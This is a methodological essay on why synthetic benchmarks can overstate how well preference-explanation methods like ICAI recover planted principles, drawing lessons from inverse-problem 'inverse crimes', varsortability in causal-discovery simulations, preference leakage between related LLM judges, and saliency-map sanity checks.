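A tester can find out which part is at fault by scoring both the reported and the planted constitutions with an LLM and with a simple rule, such as a majority vote. Suppose the reported constitution scores 90% with the LLM and 70% with the majority vote. If the planted constitution also drops by 20 points, the majority vote poorly matches how the labeler combined its principles. If the planted constitution stays at 90%, the LLM was probably compensating for something missing from the reported one.

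## How synthetic data can overstate a method's success

A method can score close to the maximum on a synthetic test and still do badly on human choices, because synthetic data is often easier to explain. The causes are well understood, and a tester can remove most of them.

### Principles a model would guess

An LLM can already predict fairly well what people like in a chatbot's answers, so it may output a planted principle such as helpfulness without learning anything from the labels.

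A *no-data baseline* measures how much of a score comes from such guesses. The tester asks the same LLM to guess the principles without seeing any labels, then scores the guesses against the planted list as if they were the method's output. Only an improvement on this score is evidence that the method learned from the labels. Findeis and colleagues ran a related baseline in which an LLM picks responses without a constitution. This tests whether the LLM can predict the labels unaided, not whether it can name the principles.

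The baseline depends on what else the LLM is given. If it is told only that the data are choices between chatbot responses, it is unlikely to guess "select lemon over raspberry ice cream". But if it is given the 30 unlabeled pairs in ICAI's orthogonal dataset, it can easily identify that the responses differ in pet, color and flavor, and then it only has to guess which pet, color and flavor are preferred. Random guesses would get 1.5 of the three principles right on average, and all three one time in eight. A tester should therefore give the LLM the unlabeled pairs, since the method is given them too.

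Another remedy is to build, for each principle, one dataset that follows it and another that follows its reverse, and to give credit only if the method identifies both. An LLM that ignores the labels and gives the same answer for both datasets therefore gets no credit.

Human labelers probably prefer helpful and polite answers, so the synthetic data should include some principles an LLM could guess. A tester can plant these alongside principles an LLM couldn't guess and report the scores separately.

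### The inverse crime

Researchers in physics and engineering often solve inverse problems, which means working backward from a measurement to its cause, for instance from a blurred signal to the sharp one. To test a method, they choose a cause, simulate the measurement it would produce, and try to recover the cause. In a 1992 textbook on scattering, David Colton and Rainer Kress called it an "inverse crime" to use the same mathematical model for both the simulation and the recovery. They wanted the data to come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver". Wirgin (2004) quotes and disputes this requirement in *The inverse crime*.

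Kaipio and Somersalo (2005), in *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems*, use the term "inverse crime" for any feature of the numerical method that makes the problem easier than it really is. Typically, the simulation and the inversion use the same model and the same discretization, the grid of points that represents a continuous quantity.

*Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a chapter from a University of Helsinki course, has a simple example. A signal $f$, sampled at 64 points, is multiplied by a matrix $A$ that blurs it, and measurement noise $\varepsilon$ is added. Multiplying the result by the inverse of the same matrix gives

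$$A^{-1}(Af + \varepsilon) = f + A^{-1}\varepsilon.$$

Without noise, the second term vanishes and the recovery looks perfect. With 1% noise, the result is useless because $A^{-1}$ greatly magnifies small errors. The noise-free test also misses this weakness because the simulation and the recovery use the same model. When the simulation uses a slightly wider blur (0.041 instead of 0.04) and a much finer grid, the recovered signal has visible errors even without noise.

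A test on synthetic data can overstate a method's success if one LLM labels the pairs, explains the labels and applies the explanation. Suppose the LLM takes "polite" to mean "contains an apology". When it labels the pairs, it picks the responses that apologize. It then outputs the explanation "select the more polite response", and when it applies that explanation, it picks the apologies again. Recovery and reconstruction accuracy are both perfect, but a person who read the explanation would predict many of the labels wrongly. Such idiosyncratic readings are probably common, since two LLMs that applied ICAI's principles to the same pairs agreed on the favored response only 72% of the time.

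ICAI's synthetic test came close to this. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses, proposed the principles, tested them and applied the constitution, although the labels came from the generation prompts and not from the model's judgment. Using more models would be cheap, since Findeis and colleagues estimate that rerunning all 18 of their synthetic experiments would cost $2.70.

The remedy in inverse problems is to generate the test data differently. For example, *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method for inverse scattering on data from one numerical solver and tests it on data from less accurate ones. For preference data, the tester can use a different model for each role or have people label the data.

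One of Wirgin's objections is that this remedy can introduce errors of its own. If the simulation follows a quadratic formula and the inversion assumes a linear one, the answer is wrong even when the method works as designed, and a bigger mismatch generally causes a bigger error. Likewise, when the labeler and the explainer understand "polite" differently, a lower score may come from that difference rather than a failure to learn from the labels. Scoring the planted constitution with the new executor shows how much of the drop comes from applying the principles.

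### Preference leakage

Two models with different names can still be closely related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines AI judges evaluating models trained on output from the judge itself or from a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained on each set of answers, so each large model had two "students". The large models then judged pairs of students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

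The leakage score compares two judges. If $w$ is a student's win rate according to its own teacher and $\bar w$ is the average of that and its win rate according to the other judge, the student's score is

$$\frac{w-\bar w}{\bar w},$$

and the leakage score is the average for the two students. If each judge says that its own student wins 60% of the time, the score is 20%.

For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score measures only how the judges differ, and a bias they share would cancel out.

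For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, Li and colleagues also tried more distant relationships:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer was trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
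| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row were also older and weaker, which may explain part of the drop. Still, in the table, switching to a sibling model appears to remove only some of the bias. A model from another developer may not be independent either if it was trained on the first model's output.

The experiment was about ranking models, so its percentages don't carry over to tests of preference-explanation methods. The mechanism still applies, because a labeler or executor that prefers text from related models will favor that text regardless of the planted principle. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones such as writing, which is a concern for tests about tone and helpfulness.

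Li and colleagues also tested fixes on human-labeled pairs in which a model related to GPT-4 had written one response. They measured the rate at which the judge wrongly preferred that response, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses didn't reduce it, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points. A tester who has to use related models could make the same adjustment, but using unrelated models is simpler.

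### Traces of how the responses were made

If an LLM writes only the preferred response in each pair, "select the response that this LLM wrote" fits every label. Henneking and Beger's test had this problem because GPT-4o rewrote responses from an older assistant, and the rewrite was always the preferred response. An executor can then score well by choosing the more fluent or modern response, even with the wrong constitution. Recovery may also suffer if the method reports "select the more fluent response" instead of the planted principle.

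LLMs can miss such traces even when a program detects them easily. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to tell which of three student models had written a response, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The large models did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' writing. Asking an LLM whether two responses come from the same source is therefore a poor check. Simulated benchmarks for causal discovery had a similar leak, because the variables' variances revealed their causal order.

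The wording of a generation prompt can also show up in the principles a method recovers. The impolite answers in ICAI's dataset were generated by asking a model how somebody would reply "rudely and lazily", offering help "but not enthusiastically". The best constitution for the reversed labels starts with "Select the response that lacks enthusiasm", which is closer to the prompt's wording than to the planted principle about politeness.

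One remedy is to have the same model rewrite both responses, one to follow the principle and the other to go against it. Rewriting the finished responses in a neutral style is less reliable. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, removing stylistic cues lowered the GPT–Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so about half the effect remained. A tester can also check for traces with control pairs, in which the model rewrites one response without a principle to follow. If the executor picks the rewrite much more than half the time, the traces are influencing its choices.

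### Clean labels and obvious differences

Labels without errors can make a badly designed method look good. For example, a method that discards any principle contradicted by even one label will never discard the planted principle on error-free data. But if the labeler errs on 20% of pairs and the principle applies to ten pairs, as in ICAI's synthetic datasets, the method keeps it only 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$).

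The remedy is to add about as much noise as human labels have. Agreement between annotators gives a rough guide. If two people follow the same principle and each errs independently at rate $\varepsilon$, they agree on a fraction

$$1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

of pairs, so 68% agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20%. This probably overestimates the noise, because people also disagree when they follow different principles.

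Tests also become easier when the two responses differ in only one obvious way. ICAI's orthogonal dataset has such pairs because its prompts instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo to "mention the color" of a T-shirt and to include the name of the ice cream flavor. An LLM that describes the most obvious difference in each pair will find all three principles.

Relabeling real pairs avoids this problem. A tester who writes new pairs can instead vary other features at random, so that the cat story is sometimes longer than the dog story, sometimes sadder, and sometimes the only one with dialogue. Each of these features could plausibly explain the label of a single pair, but none predicts the label across the whole dataset, so the method has to compare many pairs to find the planted principle.

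### Knowing how many principles to look for

The user of ICAI sets the maximum number of principles in the constitution. A tester who planted three principles in synthetic data knows that three is a good choice, but nobody knows what number is a good choice for human data.

The setting can change the score a lot. Imagine that a method ranks its candidates and puts the three planted principles first, second and fifth:

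| Principles reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 100% |

Trying several list lengths and keeping the one that best recovers the planted principles also relies on knowing those principles, though less directly. It is fairer to choose the length by a rule that would work on human data, such as one based on accuracy on held-out pairs. The tester should also vary the number of planted principles and include a dataset with none, where the right answer is an empty list.

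### Scoring on the data used for discovery

ICAI's synthetic scores came from the same 30 pairs that produced the constitutions, and some of its tests on human data used even fewer. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 choices and scored them on those same choices. One constitution includes principles about anachronistic errors and the word "plagiarism", each of which probably came from a single conversation. Useless principles can look accurate by luck on 30 pairs, and this is even more likely on nine.

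Each personal constitution worked for its own user and transferred poorly to the other. Findeis and colleagues see this as success in capturing individual differences, but constitutions that fitted only accidental features of a few conversations would produce the same pattern. They consider the lack of a split between training and test data acceptable because they wanted to explain these particular choices, not predict new ones. That is reasonable for a summary of nine choices but isn't enough to support a claim about what the user prefers.

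The remedy is to score a constitution on pairs that weren't used to write it. With only nine pairs, a tester can write a constitution from eight, predict the ninth, and repeat until every pair has been predicted once. Synthetic data makes this easier because the tester can generate more pairs.

### ICAI as evidence about synthetic images

Some researchers use ICAI in the opposite direction, to judge synthetic data by the principles ICAI finds in it. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) introduced PrefLens, a method for creating more training data for models that generate images. PrefLens starts with OpenPref, a set of 7,459 human-labelled image pairs. It makes 100 damaged copies of each preferred image by applying between 3 and 11 random distortions, such as blurring, swirling or pixelation, then selects some of the copies to serve as rejected images.

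To find out whether these pairs reflect human preferences, they ran ICAI on the PrefLens pairs, on OpenPref and on two other human datasets, and sorted the principles into six categories:

| Category | HPDv2 (human) | Pick-a-Pic v2 (human) | OpenPref (human) | PrefLens (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 8% | 14% | 4% | 19% |
| Composition | 25% | 18% | 29% | 19% |
| Lighting and color | 25% | 29% | 29% | 22% |
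| Structural fidelity | 8% | 11% | 8% | 17% |
| Prompt and style | 25% | 25% | 31% | 14% |
| Avoiding artifacts | 8% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Number of principles | 12 | 56 | 49 | 86 |

Bansal and colleagues see a "qualitative correspondence" between PrefLens and OpenPref. They say it suggests that the synthetic pairs capture characteristics of human preferences and don't just reflect the distortions.

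The numbers support this only weakly. About 33% of the principles would have to change category for the PrefLens percentages to match OpenPref's, compared with 13% between OpenPref and HPDv2 and 16% between OpenPref and Pick-a-Pic. PrefLens therefore looks less like OpenPref than the other human datasets do, even though its preferred images come from OpenPref. The biggest increases from OpenPref to PrefLens are in the categories that distortions affect most directly. Visual quality, structural fidelity and avoiding artifacts account for 39 of the 86 PrefLens principles but only 6 of OpenPref's 49.

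A closer match wouldn't have settled the question, because nobody has shown that ICAI recovers the right principles from image data. If the model that proposes principles tends to mention lighting and composition whenever it sees two pictures, ICAI will report similar categories for any two image datasets. Running ICAI on the same pairs with shuffled labels would show how similar the categories are even when the labels carry no information about preferences.

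PrefLens could serve as a test of ICAI because the rejected image in every synthetic pair is a damaged copy of the preferred one, so the reason for each label is known. The shift toward principles about quality and structure is therefore mildly encouraging for ICAI. The 12 principles about prompt and style are harder to interpret. A distortion that erases an object can make an image fit its prompt less well, but some of these principles may only reflect what a model expects people to say about pictures.

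The PrefLens pairs may still be good training data. In one comparison that didn't depend on ICAI, three people gave first place to images from a model trained on PrefLens 78% of the time, and to images from the same model trained on the original OpenPref pairs 14% of the time.

### What easy tests are good for

Easy tests are still worth running because they catch broken methods. The Helsinki chapter recommends starting with simulated data, since errors are hard to trace in real measurements. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers a technique for imaging the inside of the body with electric currents, calls a noise-free test with a shared model a natural first step. It recommends an independent model for later tests.

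Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. Suppose a working method passes 99% of the time and a broken one passes 60%, perhaps because its LLM guesses well. The working method is then only 1.65 times as likely to pass, while the broken one is 40 times as likely to fail. If ICAI had failed to find the preference for cats, there would have been little point in trying it on Chatbot Arena.

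Wirgin adds that an inverse crime can expose a flaw in the problem itself. His example is finding the position of a mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with the same exact formula for simulation and inversion, there are infinitely many solutions, spaced at regular intervals, because a wave repeats. A measurement at one frequency therefore can't locate the mirror, but comparing the solutions at two or more frequencies can resolve the ambiguity. The equivalent for preference data is a clean, same-model test in which a method keeps reporting length although the planted principle was detail. That may be a sign that the dataset needs more pairs in which the longer response is not the more detailed one.

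Some researchers also defend easy tests as a way to compare methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its experiments arguably commit the inverse crime, because the same process generates both the training and the test data. It argues that harder data might lower every score without changing which method does best. Its ranking of the methods did stay the same when the researchers varied the blur in the test images.

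That defense works only if the flaw helps all the methods equally, which may not be true of preference-explanation methods. ICAI gets its candidate principles from an LLM, so it can more easily find a planted principle that the LLM would guess. WIMHF finds its features in embeddings before any LLM describes them, so a guessable principle helps it much less. A test with guessable principles could therefore rank ICAI above WIMHF even if WIMHF were better at finding unexpected ones.

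## What causal discovery learned from its simulated benchmarks

Researchers who study cause and effect also test their methods on data with planted answers, because they seldom know the right answer for real data. In 2021, three researchers showed that a very simple program could match leading algorithms on the usual tests by exploiting a side effect of how researchers simulated the data. Simulated preference data can have similar side effects.

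### Recovering a causal graph

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from every cause to its direct effects. If rain makes a road wet and wet roads cause skids, the graph is rain → wet road → skids. A causal discovery algorithm tries to work out the arrows from a table of measurements alone. To test one, researchers usually generate a random graph with no loops, give every arrow a random weight, and simulate data from it. In a common setup, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own random noise.

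### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, start with two variables, where $A$ causes $B$:

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = wA + N_B.$$

The noise terms $N_A$ and $N_B$ are independent, with variances $V_A$ and $V_B$. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the kind with arrows and no loops.) Some algorithms choose between $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ by comparing squared errors. The error of each graph is the variance of the supposed cause, plus whatever variance remains in the supposed effect after a regression on the cause. For the true graph this comes to $V_A + V_B$. For the wrong one it is $\mathrm{Var}(B) + V_A V_B/\mathrm{Var}(B)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2V_A + V_B$. The difference simplifies to

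$$\text{error}(B \to A) - \text{error}(A \to B) = \frac{w^2 V_A\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(B) - \mathrm{Var}(A)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}.$$

The true graph therefore has the smaller error exactly when $B$ has the larger variance. Choosing the graph with the smaller error means drawing an arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

With $w = 1$ and both noise variances equal to 1, the true graph has an error of 2 and the wrong one 2.5, so the comparison gives the right answer. Now suppose someone records $A$ in millimeters instead of centimeters. Its variance rises to 100, the errors become 101 and 52, and the comparison gives the wrong answer, although only the units have changed.

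In a larger simulated graph, each variable adds its own noise to the effects of its causes, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald measure this with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they started from, with ties counted as half. If varsortability is 1, sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance puts every cause before its effects. At 0.5, variance doesn't help recover the causal order, and at 0, sorting by variance reverses it.

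Researchers often draw arrow weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, positive or negative. Two thirds of these weights are above 1 in size, which is enough to make an effect vary more than its cause if no other path connects them. With weights like these, varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all the paper's main experiments.

To see how much an algorithm could gain from this, Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline called *sortnregress*. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it and drops the weak connections. They compared it with existing algorithms on graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations per dataset. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that fit all the arrow weights to the data at once while penalizing loops.

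They then standardized the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. Sorting by variance then gave a random order, so the baseline became useless. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise, both excellent on the raw data, did far worse. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved, but neither algorithm recovered the true graph, or even the class of graphs that the data can't distinguish from it.

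The likely explanation is that variables that vary a lot have more squared error to remove. Early in the search, an algorithm that minimizes squared error strengthens the arrows into those variables, and the penalty on loops then removes the opposite arrows. In these simulations, the remaining arrows mostly point the right way. Reisach and colleagues present their account of the early steps as a conjecture, but it correctly predicts how standardization affects each algorithm.

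They also looked at a real dataset on protein signaling, with 11 variables and a graph based on expert consensus. Its varsortability was only 0.57. No algorithm consistently did best, and most did about as well as a random ordering or a graph with no arrows. This is one small dataset, but it gives no reason to expect the simulated results to carry over to real data.

### What standardization leaves behind

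Standardizing simulated data doesn't remove every clue to the direction of the arrows, because direction also affects how strongly variables correlate, and rescaling doesn't change correlations. In a chain $A \to B \to C$ with every weight and noise variance equal to 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Noise accounts for half of $B$'s variance but only a third of $C$'s, so $B$ and $C$ correlate more strongly (0.82) than $A$ and $B$ (0.71).

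A rule that points the arrows toward the stronger correlations can exploit this. Reisach and colleagues found that, with the usual weights, the rule gave the right direction for 73% of standardized three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. With smaller weights, between 0.1 and 0.9 in size, it was right only 56% of the time.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to any graph in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. They regress each variable on all the others and calculate $R^2$, the share of its variance that the others explain. In common simulations, $R^2$ also tends to rise from cause to effect, a pattern they call *R²-sortability*. Sorting standardized variables by $R^2$ beat two established algorithms, PC and FGES, on most graphs in which a few variables have many connections. On more evenly connected graphs, it matched or beat FGES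 only when R²-sortability was close to 1.

The protein data had a fairly high R²-sortability of 0.82, but sorting by $R^2$ still did poorly. It averaged 48 wrong predictions about how changing one variable would affect another, compared with 44 for PC and 53 for a graph with no arrows. Reisach and colleagues say that nobody knows how common high R²-sortability is in real data. They recommend that benchmarks include datasets with different levels of R²-sortability and report the sorting baseline next to other results.

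Other researchers have tried to generate data without these patterns. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, a 2024 paper of that name, introduced iSCM, which standardizes each variable before generating the next one, instead of standardizing the finished dataset. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, compared it with other generators and one of their own:

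| Generator | Variance along the arrows | R² along the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Usual simulation | Rises strongly | Rises |
| Weights scaled as if a variable's causes were independent | Falls | Falls |
| Noise and causes each contribute half | No trend | Falls as strongly as it usually rises |
| iSCM | No trend | Falls mildly in dense graphs |
| DAG Onion, which picks the correlations before the weights | Falls strongly | Rises mildly in sparse graphs, falls mildly in dense ones |
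| Herman and colleagues' generator | No trend | Falls mildly |

Every attempt to remove the patterns left another pattern in place or created a new one, but all the new generators changed the ranking of algorithms. NOTEARS performed far better than most other algorithms on the usual data but lost its lead on all the alternatives.

Herman and colleagues argue that a tester should remove only the patterns that real data wouldn't have. They consider rising variance unrealistic because the length of a chain depends on which variables a researcher chose to include. If we leave $A$ out of the chain above, $B$ becomes the first variable, but its variance is still 2. But a mild fall in $R^2$ is to be expected, because a variable with many effects is easy to predict from them, as the noise in the effects partly cancels out. They also cite two real systems, a river network and a laboratory apparatus,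 with opposite extremes of sortability, so a benchmark with only one level would misrepresent at least one of them.

### Benchmarks built from real data

Starting from real data doesn't remove the problem. Much of the evidence comes from research on treatment effects, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug, so researchers often keep real patient characteristics and simulate the outcomes, much as a tester relabels real response pairs.

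In 2021, Curth and colleagues changed the simulated outcomes in IHDP, a popular benchmark of this kind, to make the treatment effect linear, but kept the patient characteristics the same. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that this significantly shifted the ranking of methods. A seemingly minor choice about the simulated part can therefore determine which method looks best, however realistic the rest of the data is.

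Poinsot and colleagues then tested RealCause, a tool that trains a generative model on real data to produce new benchmark datasets. They ran it on IHDP, where the true average effect is known, and measured how far the average effect in the generated data was from the true one. They reproduced the published error of 0.17, for a true effect of 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 over 20 seeds and reached 1.77. When they kept one seed and used 100 different versions of IHDP, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. In the worst version they report, the true effect was −0.60 and the error averaged 6.2 across seeds. They also report that the method that appeared best under one seed was sometimes among the worst under another.

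A tester who publishes results from one synthetic preference dataset takes the same risk. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI repeatedly on the same synthetic data, which shows how much its output varies between runs, but they generated each dataset only once.

### The case for synthetic tests

Despite these problems, Poinsot and colleagues argue that synthetic tests are necessary. Real data doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, and testers can't vary its noise or complexity at will. Semi-synthetic data is more realistic, but the tools that generate it, like RealCause, can be wrong, so Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to test those tools on fully synthetic data before relying on them.

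They acknowledge that synthetic data includes only what its makers thought to include, and that the field needs more real experiments. They see synthetic data and real experiments as complementary, since real experiments are expensive, sometimes unethical, and too few to show how a method behaves across many conditions.

Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to describe five things about any synthetic test: the causal models it covers, the questions it asks about them, the data the method receives, the procedure that generates the examples, and how often that procedure produces each kind of example. Researchers often leave out the last two, although an average score depends on the mix of examples. Poinsot and colleagues also want tests in which a method's assumptions fail, and shared platforms that make results comparable.

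Their tests of CausalNF, a method for answering "what if" questions, show why it helps to test a method on data that break its assumptions. CausalNF assumes smooth, reversible relationships between variables, but breaking this assumption in one set of simulations did not significantly increase its errors. In another test, two causal models produced identical data but implied different answers. CausalNF consistently gave the answers implied by one model, so it made large errors whenever the other was true. Testing it only on the first model would have made it look accurate.

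Some of the same researchers turned these recommendations into software. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, have the user define a "Space of Interest", meaning a class of causal models, questions and data. The program then draws random examples from it and computes the right answers. In one experiment, they drew 500 causal models from each of several spaces and asked four methods to estimate average effects. The table gives each method's mean squared error:

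| Method | Linear relationships | Small neural networks | Larger graphs | Larger graphs, 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.078 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

The last two columns also use neural networks, and every column but the last uses 1,000 observations. DCM was the best method for linear relationships and the worst in all the other spaces. The averages don't show that VACA crashed or gave invalid numbers in 53% of the linear tests, or that DCM's largest error there was 34.

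Panayiotou and colleagues prove that for one class of discrete models, CausalProfiler can generate every possible dataset in the chosen space. Some of those datasets almost never occur, however, and the proof doesn't cover the comparison above, which used continuous variables. Panayiotou and colleagues recommend checking which kinds of examples are rare in a sample. They also warn that results may not transfer to real data, since the user still has to guess which space resembles the real problem.

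### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

*Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (2018), by the economists Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, tests the common advice to simulate data that resembles your own dataset and use whichever method does best on it. It tries two ways of simulating the data. A "placebo" simulation takes untreated people and labels some of them as treated, so the true effect is zero. A "structured" simulation fits statistical distributions to the real data and draws new samples from them.

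The study's real data came from a 1970s US job-training program that randomly assigned people to training or a control group. Comparing the two groups gives a trustworthy estimate of the program's effect on earnings, $1,794. The study replaced the control group with people from a national survey, drew 1,000 samples, and measured how close seven methods came to that estimate. It then ran both kinds of simulation on each sample to see whether they ranked the methods correctly. It repeated this with two variations of the data in which the true effect was known exactly.

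For bias, meaning a method's average error in one direction, choosing a method by simulation was no better than choosing at random and often worse. In two of the three cases, the simulated rankings were negatively correlated with the true ones. In one case, the method ranked best in simulation had at least 30 times the bias of the actual best method.

The simulations did better on mean squared error, which also counts random variation from sample to sample. Their rankings of the methods correlated positively with the true rankings, though the chosen method's error was up to twice the lowest. But a simple bootstrap, which reruns each method on random resamples of the real data, was at least as good and often much better.

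A smaller example shows how a simulation based on real data can go wrong. A placebo simulation builds its fake treatment group from untreated people. When outcomes varied more among treated people than among untreated ones, it picked the better of two methods only 1.9% of the time, because it left out the extra variation that determined which method was better. Without that difference in variation, it was right 97.6% of the time.

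Relabeled preference data can have the same kind of gap. Suppose human annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar responses, but a tester flips planted labels at random. The responses are real and the overall error rate may be right, but the test could still rank two methods wrongly if errors on similar pairs hurt one more than the other. Advani and colleagues suggest varying features such as sample size and noise to see which ones affect each method. They also advise applying several methods to the real data and comparing the results.

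### Better than random guessing?

A comparison between algorithms can't show whether any of them works. Even random guessing can get respectable scores. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives an example with five variables, which have ten possible connections. The true graph has eight of these, and each random graph has seven. Over 1,000 random graphs, the median precision is 0.86 and the median recall is 0.75, which means six of the seven guessed connections are correct.

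The expected scores are easy to calculate. If $m_{\text{max}}$ connections are possible, $m_{\text{true}}$ are real and a random graph contains $m_{\text{est}}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{precision}] = \frac{m_{\text{true}}}{m_{\text{max}}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{recall}] = \frac{m_{\text{est}}}{m_{\text{max}}}.$$

Precision is high by chance when most possible connections are real, and recall is high by chance when the procedure reports many connections. Petersen recommends reporting the score of random guessing next to every result, as a negative control.

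Researchers have begun to compare their algorithms with random guessing. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) draws a random graph for every simulated dataset, with as many arrows as its algorithm reported, and counts how often the random graph scores at least as well. Matching the number of arrows matters because a method can improve some scores just by reporting very few or very many. The algorithm did substantially better than the random graphs.

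### Length as the variance of preference data

Length may play the same role in preference data that variance plays in simulated graphs. If a tester asks an LLM to write a more detailed and a less detailed response to each prompt, the more detailed one will usually be longer. As a counterpart to varsortability, the tester can quickly compute the share of pairs in which the planted principle favors the longer response.

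The counterpart of sortnregress is a program that counts words, headings, list items and exclamation marks, then reports whichever count best matches the labels. If it predicts the labels about as well as ICAI or WIMHF, the test hasn't shown that that method can do more than count. A tester could run the counting program on every synthetic dataset and publish its score.

Making the two responses equally long is like standardizing, and it may leave other traces. A detailed response of 100 words probably contains more numbers and proper names than a vague one of the same length. Running the counting program again on the length-matched pairs would reveal some of these. A tester could also follow the advice about R²-sortability and build several datasets, with the favored response longer in, say, 50%, 70% and 90% of pairs, to see how much each method depends on length.

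The analogy is imperfect because the variance of a measurement depends on an arbitrary choice of units, while annotators can see how long a response is and often prefer the longer one. A method that reports a preference for length in human data may therefore be right. Removing every link between length and the planted principle would make the test less realistic, and Herman and colleagues make a similar argument about removing every pattern from simulated graphs.

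The shortcut also affects different scores in causal discovery and preference tests. Sorting variables by variance can recover the planted graph itself, so it inflates the recovery score. Choosing the longer response mainly inflates reconstruction accuracy, because it can reproduce the labels without recovering the planted principle. In preference tests, recovery scores are more vulnerable to good guesses by an LLM, so these tests need a no-data baseline. NOTEARS can't make such guesses because it works only with columns of numbers.

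Finally, Petersen's formulas require a complete list of possible answers. Five variables have ten possible connections, but nobody can list every principle that might explain a choice. A tester can instead draw at random from the method's own candidates. If ICAI has 100 candidate principles after clustering, three of which match the three planted ones, a random list of five has an expected precision of 3% and an expected recall of 5%. Beating those figures shows that ICAI chooses among its candidates better than chance. The tester still needs the shuffled-label control to check whether ICAI would have proposed the same candidates regardless of the labels.

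## What interpretability learned from models with known mechanisms

Interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks reach their outputs. Like people who explain preference data, they rarely know the right answer, so they can mistake a wrong explanation for a right one. To check their methods, they have tested them on scrambled networks, relabeled datasets, networks compiled from short programs, and language models trained to hide a behavior. Not all of their results apply to preference data, because their methods explain networks rather than datasets. But WIMHF relies on one of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, and recent tests of it are discouraging.

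### Scrambled networks and shuffled labels

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

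As more of the network was randomized, the Gradients and GradCAM maps changed a lot, as they should, but the Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed. Those maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network. They had seemed convincing because people expect to see an outline of a bird.

Integrated Gradients, another method, partly failed. After scrambling, the bird was still visible in the map and the pixels with the largest scores were much the same, but the signs of the scores no longer matched. The method roughly multiplies each pixel's value by the network's sensitivity to it, so much of the map's shape comes from the image. For example, a black pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the network has learned.

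Similarly, only part of WIMHF's output depends on the labels. It finds its features without them, so shuffling the labels would leave every description unchanged, and only the coefficients can show whether the labels had any effect. A tester who runs a shuffled-label control should therefore compare the direction and size of each reported preference as well as its topic.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. It trained networks to classify one of two objects in an image, such as a digit and a shape. Some methods highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks looked clearly different from those for a random network. This reversed some of the 2018 findings, though it didn't challenge the idea behind the test. When an image contains only a digit on a black background, there is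 little else to highlight, so good and useless explanations can look alike. Preference pairs that differ only in whether a story is about a cat or a dog have the same weakness.

### Relabeled images and reviews

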